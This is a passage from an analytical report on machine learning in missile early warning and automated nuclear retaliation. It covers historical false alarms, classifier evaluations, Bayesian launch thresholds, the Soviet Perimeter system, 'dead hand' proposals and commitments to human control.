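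Forden and colleagues infer that Russia recognized the mistake because of its satellites. Russia had a full set of them in 1995, and they showed no launches from the American missile fields. An attack to blind the radars made little sense if no further attack followed. But the satellites could not rule out an attack from submarines, because Russia had no reliable coverage of the oceans.

If a research rocket and a Trident produced the same reading on a low-resolution radar, no amount of training would have let a learned classifier tell them apart from that reading alone. A classifier could also have used the launch site, and might have learned from earlier launches that rockets from Andøya were harmless. But it might then have dismissed a real Trident fired from a submarine nearby. The most useful evidence would have come from outside the sensors, such as a notice that scientists were about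 to launch a rocket.

American officers had faced a similar problem on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of its troop training. Sensors identified all four as missiles, and a better missile classifier would have done the same. The problem was the "fan", the area where a missile might land, estimated from the first part of its flight. Odom (1980) recorded in a White House memorandum, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

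Some in the West saw the 1995 alarm as a possible failure of Russian command and control, while Russian experts replied that their system had worked. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) rates it as more serious than the 1983 alarm and equates it with the highest stage of the American warning procedure. The president joins the discussion at that stage, which the United States has never reached.

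### Friendly aircraft as missiles, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, as it returned to its base in Kuwait, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. All three men aboard the two aircraft died. A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado.

The battery's radar tracked the Tornado as it descended. The aircraft gave no valid answer to an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot computer compared the aircraft's flight with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed they were its target, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

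The board found that the criteria for this class were very broad, covering many anti-radiation missiles from around the world when they could have been limited to those Iraq might have used. The crew did not discover the error before firing. Their battery was operating largely on its own, and some of its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. American investigators concluded that the system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

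Learned classifiers had better prospects in the Patriot case than in any of the nuclear cases, because coalition flights would have supplied abundant recordings of jets coming in to land. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units. It pointed out that with millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, even a very improbable failure was likely to occur.

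But people would still have had to define the classes. If the designers had labelled every anti-radiation missile as a threat, the training examples would have covered the same wide range of speeds and descents as the written criteria, and some friendly jets might still have fallen within that range. The designers would also have had to adjust the scores for a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly. Narrowing the class to Iraqi weapons would have helped either a classifier or a program using written criteria, at the risk of missing a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

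### The count of 20,784 "false indications"

Accounts of nuclear near-misses often state that American warning systems produced 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, and that more than 5% of them needed a second look. The number almost certainly comes from NORAD's records of conferences between duty officers. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), the naval thesis whose figures Hayes reproduces, lists these conferences up to 1983.

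| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The routine conferences add up to 17,796. That leaves 2,988 for 1984, in line with the four years before it. The 999 conferences on a possible threat equal 5.6% of the routine total, which matches the claim about second looks. The claim's figure very likely comes from these totals, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

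"False indications" seems to be the wrong name for what NORAD was counting. The first two columns of figures record missile display conferences, the lowest of three levels of conference, which duty officers held whenever sensors detected something that needed evaluating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes these conferences as a routine response to foreign missile launches, so many of the events were real launches that did not threaten North America. According to Hart and Goldwater, every routine conference from January 1979 to June 1980 followed either a physical event that sensors had detected or a change in the sensors' position or settings.

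The 5% is probably not a share of the 20,784 either, because Hart and Goldwater give the conferences on possible threats as a separate group. The two columns should therefore be added. Marsh left the routine conferences out of her analysis, and Barrett and colleagues count only the 43 to 255 a year that dealt with possible threats.

Marsh attributes the growth in conferences after 1979 to more sensitive sensors that needed testing and calibration, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria for calling a conference. The rise therefore does not mean that the detectors were getting worse. The series also cannot give a consistent false-alarm rate, because NORAD changed its definition of an alarm partway through.

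The count also omits the kind of fault that occurred in June 1980. NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers and communications equipment before then, though its spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year. Such faults were rare beside thousands of sensor events, but they rose much further up the chain. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, the level that brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff:

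- On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon took a rocket body that was falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine.
- On 9 November 1979, simulated data reached the live screens.
- On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched the four training missiles.
- On 3 June 1980, the chip failed.

Data handling caused two of the four false alarms, or three of five if we count the repeat on 6 June, which GAO also lists as a threat assessment conference. Of the other two, one was a falling rocket body, which a classifier could learn to recognise because many old rocket stages fall back to Earth. The other was a real training launch whose destination was in doubt. These are very small numbers, and NORAD fixed the specific faults of 1979 and 1980, although GAO found in 1985 that its system was still reporting false events. A classifier trained on the thousands of routine detections might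 have spared duty officers many conferences but prevented only one of these four alarms.

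## Evidence that machine learning reduces false alarms

Most published evidence that learned classifiers reduce errors comes from routine clutter, the harmless events that sensors pick up every day. Warning systems record thousands of these events a month, and operators have already labeled most of them, so a classifier should do well on them.

### The Space Force's false track filter

Space Systems Command calls its project False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Anita McCorvey, a civil servant whose team maintains the infrared warning satellites, won an internal competition with the idea in 2022, and the prize covered $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget. Northrop Grumman developed the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American warning satellites.

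The program learns from logs of past operations. For each new track, it computes dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. Sodders reports that in a proof of concept on more than 100,000 tracks, the program could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. Raising the brightness threshold could also have removed most of the false tracks, but it would probably have removed some dim missiles too.

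An 80% cut in false tracks would leave operators with about 1,300 tracks a month instead of roughly 6,500, or about two an hour instead of nine. There would still be about 240 false tracks for every real event, down from 1,200, so any one track would almost certainly be false. The reduction may be smaller, because Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives the figure only for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and the 6,500 may include tracks from others.

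Sodders does not report how many of the 100,000 tracks were real missiles. At the usual ratio there would have been about 83, and a filter that occasionally discards a missile could easily classify all 83 correctly. Sodders also does not report whether the developers tested the filter on tracks kept out of its training. The figures come from the organisations that built and bought the filter, and no outside group has published a check of them.

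The two organisations also describe the filter differently. Sodders writes that it will reduce the false events "presented to operators". Northrop's John Stengel told Defense News (*Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing*, 2024) that the system would still show operators a track that did not look like a real missile, and let them decide. If the software hides doubtful tracks, operators won't see a real missile that gets a low score. If it only marks them, operators can still spot the missile but have as many tracks on the screen as before.

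Stengel expects false tracks to increase as sensors become more sensitive. If the number of tracks rose fivefold, a filter that removed 80% of the false ones would only bring operators' workload back to about its original level.

Space Systems Command planned to accept the filter for operations by March 2025, but there seems to be no public record that it did. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery of FORGE, the new ground system. Space Operations Command's notice of the delivery does not mention the filter. *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System*, a Firefly Aerospace press release, says the delivery "fully transitioned" the processing of mission data. Unless engineers carried the filter over, it may have become obsolete at that squadron within months. The main warning squadron, which is due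 to move to FORGE by early 2027, could still be using the old software, with or without the filter.

SciTec (2025), the developer of FORGE, says its image processing, signal detection and machine learning make the system more sensitive, so that it can detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". The company makes no claim about false alarms.

Even a much better classifier may not reduce false alarms, because designers can use the improvement to reduce misses instead. In the earlier example, adding duration to brightness cut both false alarms and misses from 2.3% to 0.6%. The designers could instead have left false alarms at 2.3% and cut misses to 0.13%.

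### Earthquakes and nuclear tests

Armed forces rarely publish comparisons of old and new warning methods on the same data. The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the CTBTO in Vienna, is more open. Its stations around the world record vibrations in the ground and sound in the oceans and the air. Like missile warning, the work consists of looking for a very rare event among many harmless ones, most of them earthquakes, by combining readings from separate sensors. It proceeds in three steps:

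1. At each station, software compares the average signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and reports a detection when the ratio crosses a threshold.
2. A program groups detections from several stations into an "event", with an estimated place, time and size.
3. Analysts check the events. They reject those that never happened, often because the program joined unrelated signals, and add those it missed.

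The automatic lists appear one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. That is too slow for missile warning, but the delay gives analysts time to produce a large set of careful labels.

For the second step, the data centre has long used a program called Global Association, which searches a grid of points on the globe for combinations of detections that could come from the same event. In 2009 researchers began work on a replacement, NET-VISA. It uses a probability model of how events produce signals, including the chance that a given station will miss one. Much of the model comes from physics. The program learns the rest from the analysts' corrections, and every week it updates most of its estimates for earthquake signals using the previous 60 days of data. It drops a candidate event if other explanations for the signals are more probable than the event itself.

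Both programs processed the data centre's detections from July 2018 to July 2019, and the analysts' final bulletin was the standard for judging their results. The last row of the table is derived from the other rows.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the final bulletin that the program found | 70% | 86% |
| Events in the final bulletin that it missed | 30% | 14% |
| Share of its own events absent from the final bulletin | 56% | 53% |
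| Such unconfirmed events per 1,000 in the final bulletin | about 880 | about 960 |

NET-VISA cut missed events by more than half. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), a paper from the research group behind the program, had reported a similar reduction of 60%. But NET-VISA also produced about 8% more unconfirmed events than the older program because it proposed more events overall. This partly reflects its engineers' priorities. When they chose how many days of data to train it on, they gave a false event one-tenth the weight of a missed one.

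The comparison overstates NET-VISA's performance in one respect and understates it in another. A review at the CTBTO (2023) found that some of NET-VISA's events break the data centre's rules on what counts as an event, and that enforcing the rules lowers its performance by 5%. But some of the "unconfirmed" events were real. In one trial, analysts re-examined three days of data they had already reviewed and accepted 42 of 116 candidates that only NET-VISA had proposed. The analysts' list of events was therefore incomplete, and a program trained on such a list may learn to reject the kinds of real event that analysts overlook.

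The data centre has used NET-VISA alongside the older program since 2018 to suggest extra events to analysts. The centre's engineers were still modifying NET-VISA in September 2025, according to CTBTO's *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (2025).

A newer study comes closer to the Space Force's filter, because its classifier sorts events that another program has already reported. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) used 587,407 events from the data centre's first automatic list, of which analysts had confirmed only 42%. They trained several classifiers on data up to October 2022 and tested them on data from the following year. They set each classifier's threshold to keep 95% of the real events, then measured how many false events it rejected.

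| Classifier | Information it used | False events rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Depth, size and counts of stations | 30% |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus how well the recorded signals fit the proposed event | 35% |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus how well the pattern of detecting and silent stations fits | 59% |
| Random forest | Which stations were working and which detected the event | 64% |
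| Random forest | All of the above | 72% |

Logistic regression adds up its inputs using learned weights, so analysts can see why it rejected an event. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and is harder to follow. The biggest improvement came from using evidence from stations that detected nothing. If a supposed earthquake was strong enough for a nearby station to record but the station recorded nothing, the event is probably false. Global Association does not use this evidence when it forms events. Missile warning officers used the same kind of evidence to recognise that the raids reported in 1979 and 1980 were false.

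Cohen and colleagues also ran simulations with varying amounts of training data. Logistic regression using the physics-based inputs outperformed a random forest using only the raw readings, and its lead was largest when there were few training examples. That is encouraging for missile warning, where engineers understand launch physics well but have few recordings of some kinds of event.

These results depend on accepting a 5% loss of real events. If the test year had the same mix as the whole dataset, the best classifier would have removed about 25,800 of some 36,000 false events and discarded about 1,300 real ones. Seismologists may accept that for a first list that analysts will check, but a missile warning centre could not discard one launch in twenty. A threshold that kept more real events would also reject fewer false ones. The Space Force reported a larger cut in false alarms with no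 real events lost. Missile tracks may be easier to sort than weak earthquakes, or its proof of concept may have contained too few difficult cases.

These comparisons also don't measure how well either method detects nuclear explosions, which the network exists to find, because almost all the events are natural. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the older program detected every one. NET-VISA learns where earthquakes usually happen, so it might give a low score to an explosion where earthquakes are rare. To guard against this, its designers gave every location a nonzero probability. When they ran it on data from 2013, that year's North Korean test scored 821.5, and its location lowered the score by only 12.7 points. A strong signal can outweigh an unusual location, but a small explosion would have a lower score before any deduction for location.

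### Arguments about nuclear false alarms

Some analysts expect machine learning to help with both clutter and the rare alarms that reach commanders. Depp and Scharre argue in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if states implement it properly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also expect this benefit.

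One proposal is a program that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Agahi takes it from Hruby and Miller's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. Such a program might have helped in 1983, when sunlit clouds caused a false alarm.

The library contains only missiles that somebody has already observed. Stengel acknowledged this weakness in Northrop's filter and said the company would have to add new weapons to the training as countries develop them. Seismologists have tried a similar method that compares new signals with old ones from nearby events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* reports that few have adopted it for nuclear monitoring because it cannot find events in places with no earlier ones. If a bright plume matches nothing in the library, the designers of a warning system have to choose between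 dismissing it, which could mean missing a new missile, and reporting it, which brings back the false alarm. Even a match may not show whether a launch is an attack, since it would not have shown where the Soviet training missiles of March 1980 were going to land.

Agahi also suggests that AI could detect faulty sensors by looking for unusual patterns in their readings, an idea from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. But a program that checked only the sensors would have found nothing wrong in November 1979 or June 1980, when the errors arose in the computers behind the sensors. A real attack would also produce very unusual readings, so the program would have to distinguish an attack from a faulty sensor.

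The third proposal, also in Agahi's article, is to combine signature matching with other sensor and intelligence data. Officers resolved most of the historical alarms by comparing sources, and software could compare more sources faster. The benefit depends on whether errors in the sources are independent.

Finally, Messmer writes that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, though it could also add false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, attribute the argument about extra time to Cox and Williams (2021), among others, and contrast it with the view that machines may act so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can intervene.

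Software can save time by detecting a dim launch earlier, matching satellite and radar tracks, or dismissing a reflection sooner. It cannot shorten the wait for a ballistic missile to fly far enough to reveal its target, and much of the remaining time goes to conversations between people. Automated tools aren't always quicker than operators. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the US military's media service, reports that one Space Force operator beat an automated system at a key task "100% of the time" and made missile reports faster and more accurate. The article is publicity and does not give the number of trials, but it shows that the Space Force does not assume automated systems will outperform its operators.

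### The Pentagon's request for confidence-scored alerts

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that applies several of these ideas. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request with a deadline of 24 September 2026, it invited companies to propose AI tools that combine live video, satellite images, radar, other sensor data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The tools must attach a confidence score to each alert, show their reasoning and record where the data came from.

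DIU requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two seconds. The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but also cope with bursts of 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Such bursts seem most likely when many things are happening at once, as they would in a large attack.

The request sets no maximum rate for false alarms or missed attacks. Companies must supply documentation that lets the government evaluate their models and data. Evidence that a tool is faster and more accurate than existing systems counts in a company's favour, as does the ability to generate or use synthetic data, but DIU requires neither.

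DIU also wants "high-confidence notifications" about objects that are close together, even when the data are poor. A calibrated classifier would normally become less confident as its data got worse, so a company that took this request literally could build software that is overconfident.

The two-second goal would make little difference to a president with 25 minutes, or even three, to decide, but it matters more to crews who have to shoot something down. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) links the request to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators must quickly decide when to use scarce interceptors such as the Patriot. DIU does not mention nuclear forces, though nuclear warning uses many of the same sensors.

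The alerts are supposed to work whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises the software and steps in when necessary, or the workflow is automated. For automated workflows, DIU asks for a direct connection for sending the tool's results to command-and-control software. DIU does not specify what that software may do with an alert, or how high the confidence score would have to be before it acted without a person.

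## From an alarm to an automatic launch

A machine that retaliates on its own needs a fixed rule for when an alarm is strong enough to act on. The right rule depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, how strongly the alarm points to one, and how much worse a mistaken launch would be than a failure to retaliate. Testing the classifier helps estimate only the second of these. Nobody can measure the other two, so people would have to choose them.

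### What an alarm proves when attacks are rare

Suppose a classifier detects every attack and raises a false alarm for one in 10,000 harmless events. If one event in a million is an attack, a million events will produce, on average, one real alarm and about 100 false ones. The classifier labels 99.99% of events correctly, yet only about 1% of its alarms are real.

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the general result. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

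odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Statisticians call the odds of an attack before the alarm the prior odds and the odds afterwards the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio here is 10,000, because the alarm is certain during an attack and has a 1 in 10,000 chance otherwise. Multiplying prior odds of one to a million by this ratio gives posterior odds of one to 100.

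One in a million is only an illustration and is probably too high. At that rate, the Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month would include a nuclear attack about once every 13 years.

Even a perfect missile classifier would raise alarms at tests and satellite launches. In the Space Force's figures, about one event in 1,200 is a real missile. If none of those missiles belongs to an attack, the classifier's alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1,200 for an attack, which raises the chance of an attack to only about 0.1%. More evidence has to come from sources such as the number of missiles, their heading and a second sensor. The likelihood ratios of two sensors can be multiplied only if the sensors' errors are unrelated, in which case two ratios of 10,000 give a combined ratio of 100 million.

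### The threshold for launching

Let p be the probability of an attack given the alarm. Let L_false be the loss from launching when there is no attack, and L_miss the loss from failing to retaliate when there is one. Both are measured relative to the correct choice, which has a loss of zero.

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | L_false |
| Do not launch | L_miss | 0 |

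The expected loss from launching is (1 − p) × L_false, and the expected loss from not launching is p × L_miss. Launching has the smaller expected loss only if

p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the designers judge a false launch to be 99 times worse than a missed retaliation, the machine should launch only when the probability of an attack exceeds 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the evidence it needs:

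likelihood ratio needed = (L_false / L_miss) ÷ prior odds

With prior odds of one to a million, the likelihood ratio has to be 99 million. If the chance of an attack was 1% before the alarm, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and a ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801, is enough.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Likelihood ratio needed to launch | Chance of an attack after an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 |
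|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 9,801 | 99% |
| 10% | 891 | 99.9% |

The ratio of 99 is an assumption, as are the prior odds. Someone who thinks retaliation would save nobody could set L_miss close to zero, and then no realistic alarm would justify a launch. Someone who thinks retaliation would destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired would set L_miss higher.

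L_miss also depends on whether a state could still retaliate later. If its submarines could strike back the next day, it loses little by waiting. A state that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has more reason to act on weak evidence. Analysts describe this choice in terms of launch postures. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Barrett writes that launch on warning and launch under attack differ mainly in how much evidence they require and how long that evidence takes to collect.

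### The same classifier in a crisis

The last column of the table shows why automating launch from a classifier's alarms is far more dangerous in a crisis. In calm times, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 leaves a 1% chance of attack, and a machine that follows the rule does nothing. If the chance before the alarm rises to 1%, the same alarm from the same sensors and classifier raises it to 99%, and the machine launches, so a false alarm that would have been harmless in calm times starts a war.

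In the brightness detector described earlier, noise averages 0 and a missile averages 4. If every missile were part of an attack, the rule would require a reading of about 6.6 in calm times and 4.3 in the crisis. Noise alone exceeds 4.3 about 430,000 times as often as it exceeds 6.6.

Crises may also produce more false alarms. Barrett models calm periods and crises separately using fault trees, diagrams that trace how smaller failures could combine into a mistaken launch. In his model, only mid-level alarms can lead to a mistaken launch in calm periods. For crises, he adds any low-level alarm that operators cannot explain before leaders have to decide. Forces on both sides are also likely to be moving and exercising more than usual in a crisis. If false alarms become more common, a likelihood ratio calculated from peacetime records would overstate the evidence for an attack just when the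 rule required less evidence.

Designers could also misunderstand what the 1% refers to. Suppose intelligence officers estimate a 1% chance that the other side will attack at some point during a month-long crisis. If the classifier examines 6,500 events that month, the chance that any particular event is an attack is about one in 650,000. A machine that used 1% for every event would calculate a 99% chance of attack after an alarm, when the real chance was about 1.5%. It would also have a nearly even chance of raising a false alarm during the month, and a false alarm would make it launch.

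Because the rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, an error in one matters as much as an error in the other. If designers assume a 1% chance of attack and the true figure is one in 10,000, a machine that launches at a likelihood ratio of 9,801 will do so when the chance of an attack is about 50%. The same would happen if the assumed chance were right but the classifier's evidence were 100 times weaker than they thought, which could be the case if its scores were overconfident. Engineers can test a classifier on old recordings, but they can't check the prior this way.

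The estimate would therefore come from political and intelligence judgements, which one side can get wrong while the other does not. Barrett gives the example of Able Archer, a NATO exercise in autumn 1983 that he says Soviet leaders temporarily mistook for cover for a nuclear strike. NATO did not think it was in a crisis. A Soviet machine that used its leaders' estimate would have needed far less evidence to launch than the real situation called for.

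### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, is the closest publicly known thing to automated retaliation. It was meant to launch surviving missiles after a strike had killed the leaders or cut them off. Podvig writes that it used command missiles, which could carry the launch order to individual silos and bypass every level of command in between.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes an account of the system from the magazine Wired. Together with ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and Schwartz and Horowitz, it gives this sequence:

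1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it cannot, the authority to launch passes to officers in a protected bunker, who can fire the command missiles.

Writers disagree about how automatic Dead Hand was. Barrett describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time orders from national leaders. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the bunker crew had. But he cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a mode in which the reserve command post would issue the order by itself, perhaps with no human involved. The idea did not win enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Podvig's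 account has better evidence, but the two are partly compatible, since a crew could launch without orders from national leaders and still use its own judgement.

Perimeter's conditions were much harder to meet by mistake than those for a satellite warning. None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met Perimeter's conditions. A nuclear explosion on a country's own soil has a very high likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because it almost never happens without an attack. But a state that waits for an explosion has to absorb the first ones before it can respond.

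Losing contact with the leadership adds less evidence of an attack, because equipment failure or the explosion itself could cause it. If a single weapon exploded in Moscow by accident, both conditions might be met without an attack. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. A fully automatic system would have removed that discretion unless its designers had written it into the conditions. Officers in the bunker could use their discretion, but they would know little about what had happened outside.

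Under the discarded plan, the Soviet Union would have switched on automatic mode during a "threatening period" and told its adversary. The announcement was presumably meant to discourage a strike on the leadership. The plan would also have put the machine in control when the prior probability of an attack was highest and an error in that estimate would do the most harm.

### Proposals for an American dead hand

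In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated response system. They argued that hypersonic weapons and cruise missiles that are hard to detect could leave a president six minutes or less to decide. Under their plan, the president would choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They stressed that this would go further than Perimeter, which they saw as a dead man's switch, because their system would itself assess the incoming attack.

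They acknowledged serious weaknesses. A program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They thought AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They also listed other options, including forces better able to survive a first strike, and said they were not mainly concerned with which one the United States chose.

The proposal drew wide attention. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed it up as giving AI control over the launch button. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, offered a detailed reply. He disputed first that warning times had shrunk as much as Lowther and McGiffin claimed:

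- Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over long distances it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time.
- Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades.
- Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo could reach coastal cities and ports, but it could hardly reach the command centre in Nebraska.

O'Brien also doubted that a machine could assess an attack during a crisis. An adversary would have good reason to flood American sensors with misleading data beforehand, and fighting could then destroy the sensors and communication links that the machine relied on. He argued that a system designed to tolerate missing and contradictory data would solve the original problem no better than the people it replaced. He wanted AI to help analysts sort intelligence faster, and preferred simpler ways to protect command, such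 as restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft or giving submarine crews sealed orders to open if the government is destroyed.

In terms of the launch rule, O'Brien argued that L_miss had not risen much and that the likelihood ratio would fall in a crisis. Both points favour a higher threshold for launching. His argument about warning time is weaker for a short-range submarine attack. His main reply is that this danger is old, which does not show that it is small.

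Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in more detail five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and suggest the response closest to the president's earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would also order that response. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary, much as in the plan the Soviet leadership had turned down.

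As a safeguard against errors, the new version required several algorithms of different design to assess the same data and agree. If they disagreed, people would step in. This would prevent some false launches, though fewer if the algorithms had learned from the same examples. It would also make missed attacks more likely, because one mistaken algorithm could stop the process. Calling in a person would also bring back the delay that automatic mode was supposed to remove.

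In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's design, software would judge whether an attack is under way. People had to make that judgement in every nuclear false alarm of the Cold War. Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, since the president chooses the responses in advance, but those choices only cover how to answer an attack.

### How states weigh the two errors

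Most states do not publish how much worse they consider a false launch than a missed retaliation, but their forces and writings give some indication. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack and then retaliating. Podvig cites the assumption in a Soviet document that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive a first strike, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that trusts such an estimate loses relatively little by waiting for proof of an attack.

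Russian doctrine now leaves more room for a hasty launch. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on receipt of "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the reasons for preferring a delayed response still apply. The doctrine does not specify how reliable the data must be.

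Chinese specialists appear to worry more about missing an attack. Lora Saalman's 2018 paper *Fear of False Negatives* reported on a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings about AI and autonomy from universities, defence companies and military institutes. According to the Jamestown Foundation, she found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with solving the problem of false negatives. The EastWest Institute's interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy* connects this concern to fear of an American nuclear first strike. This fear makes sense for a country with a smaller arsenal, which might have few weapons left if it responded too late.

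The review is weaker evidence of Chinese policy because engineers who write about detection often try to detect more, whatever their government thinks about nuclear war. The writings also cover many kinds of military equipment, and most are well over eight years old.

More recent evidence is mixed. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the National Defense University in Beijing praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But in 2021 a writer in the armed forces' newspaper, the PLA Daily, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 in arguing against automated retaliation, and the foundation considers it unlikely that China has such a system. Even so, pressure to use AI on warning data is growing, which the foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* attributes to China's move towards launch on warning.

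Horowitz and colleagues expect that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more willing it will be to accept risky automation. They add that a government afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

Schwartz and Horowitz identify another motive, to make threats more believable. An adversary may doubt that a leader would really start a nuclear war, but a machine that launches automatically leaves less room for doubt. They tested this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to intervene. Some respondents read that Russia would carry out its nuclear threat automatically, and others that it would do so without automation. All three experiments gave some evidence that the automatic threat was more credible or more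 effective, though the results were inconsistent. The public, but not the members of parliament, also thought the automatic threat made accidental nuclear use more likely.

A state with this motive might not want to make false launches as rare as possible, because fear of an accident helps make its threat effective. The rule derived above counts only the losses after an alarm, not any advantage the state gains beforehand from appearing dangerous, so it would not describe this state's choices well.

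### Commitments to human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment, not a treaty. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that China has not made clear what it means by human control. She also finds that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 went back to broader language, calling for human control of "all relevant weapons systems." This could cover nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention them explicitly as the 2024 statement did.

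The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the information behind the decision. A government could honour the Biden–Xi statement while letting software alone judge whether an attack was under way. According to Saalman, the Trump administration had not published a nuclear posture review as of February 2026, and its 2025 AI Action Plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation. She concludes that the American position may be changing.

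Congress put a similar principle into law in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which declares it American policy that the Pentagon's use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be hard to reconcile with this, because the president would act before the attack and nobody would have to act after it.

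International agreements are weaker. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, but it does not bind states. Sixty-three countries have endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a 2024 document on military AI that emphasises human control over nuclear weapons use. China and India have not, and Saalman finds that India's official statements on military AI rarely mention nuclear weapons.

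## Attacks unlike the training data

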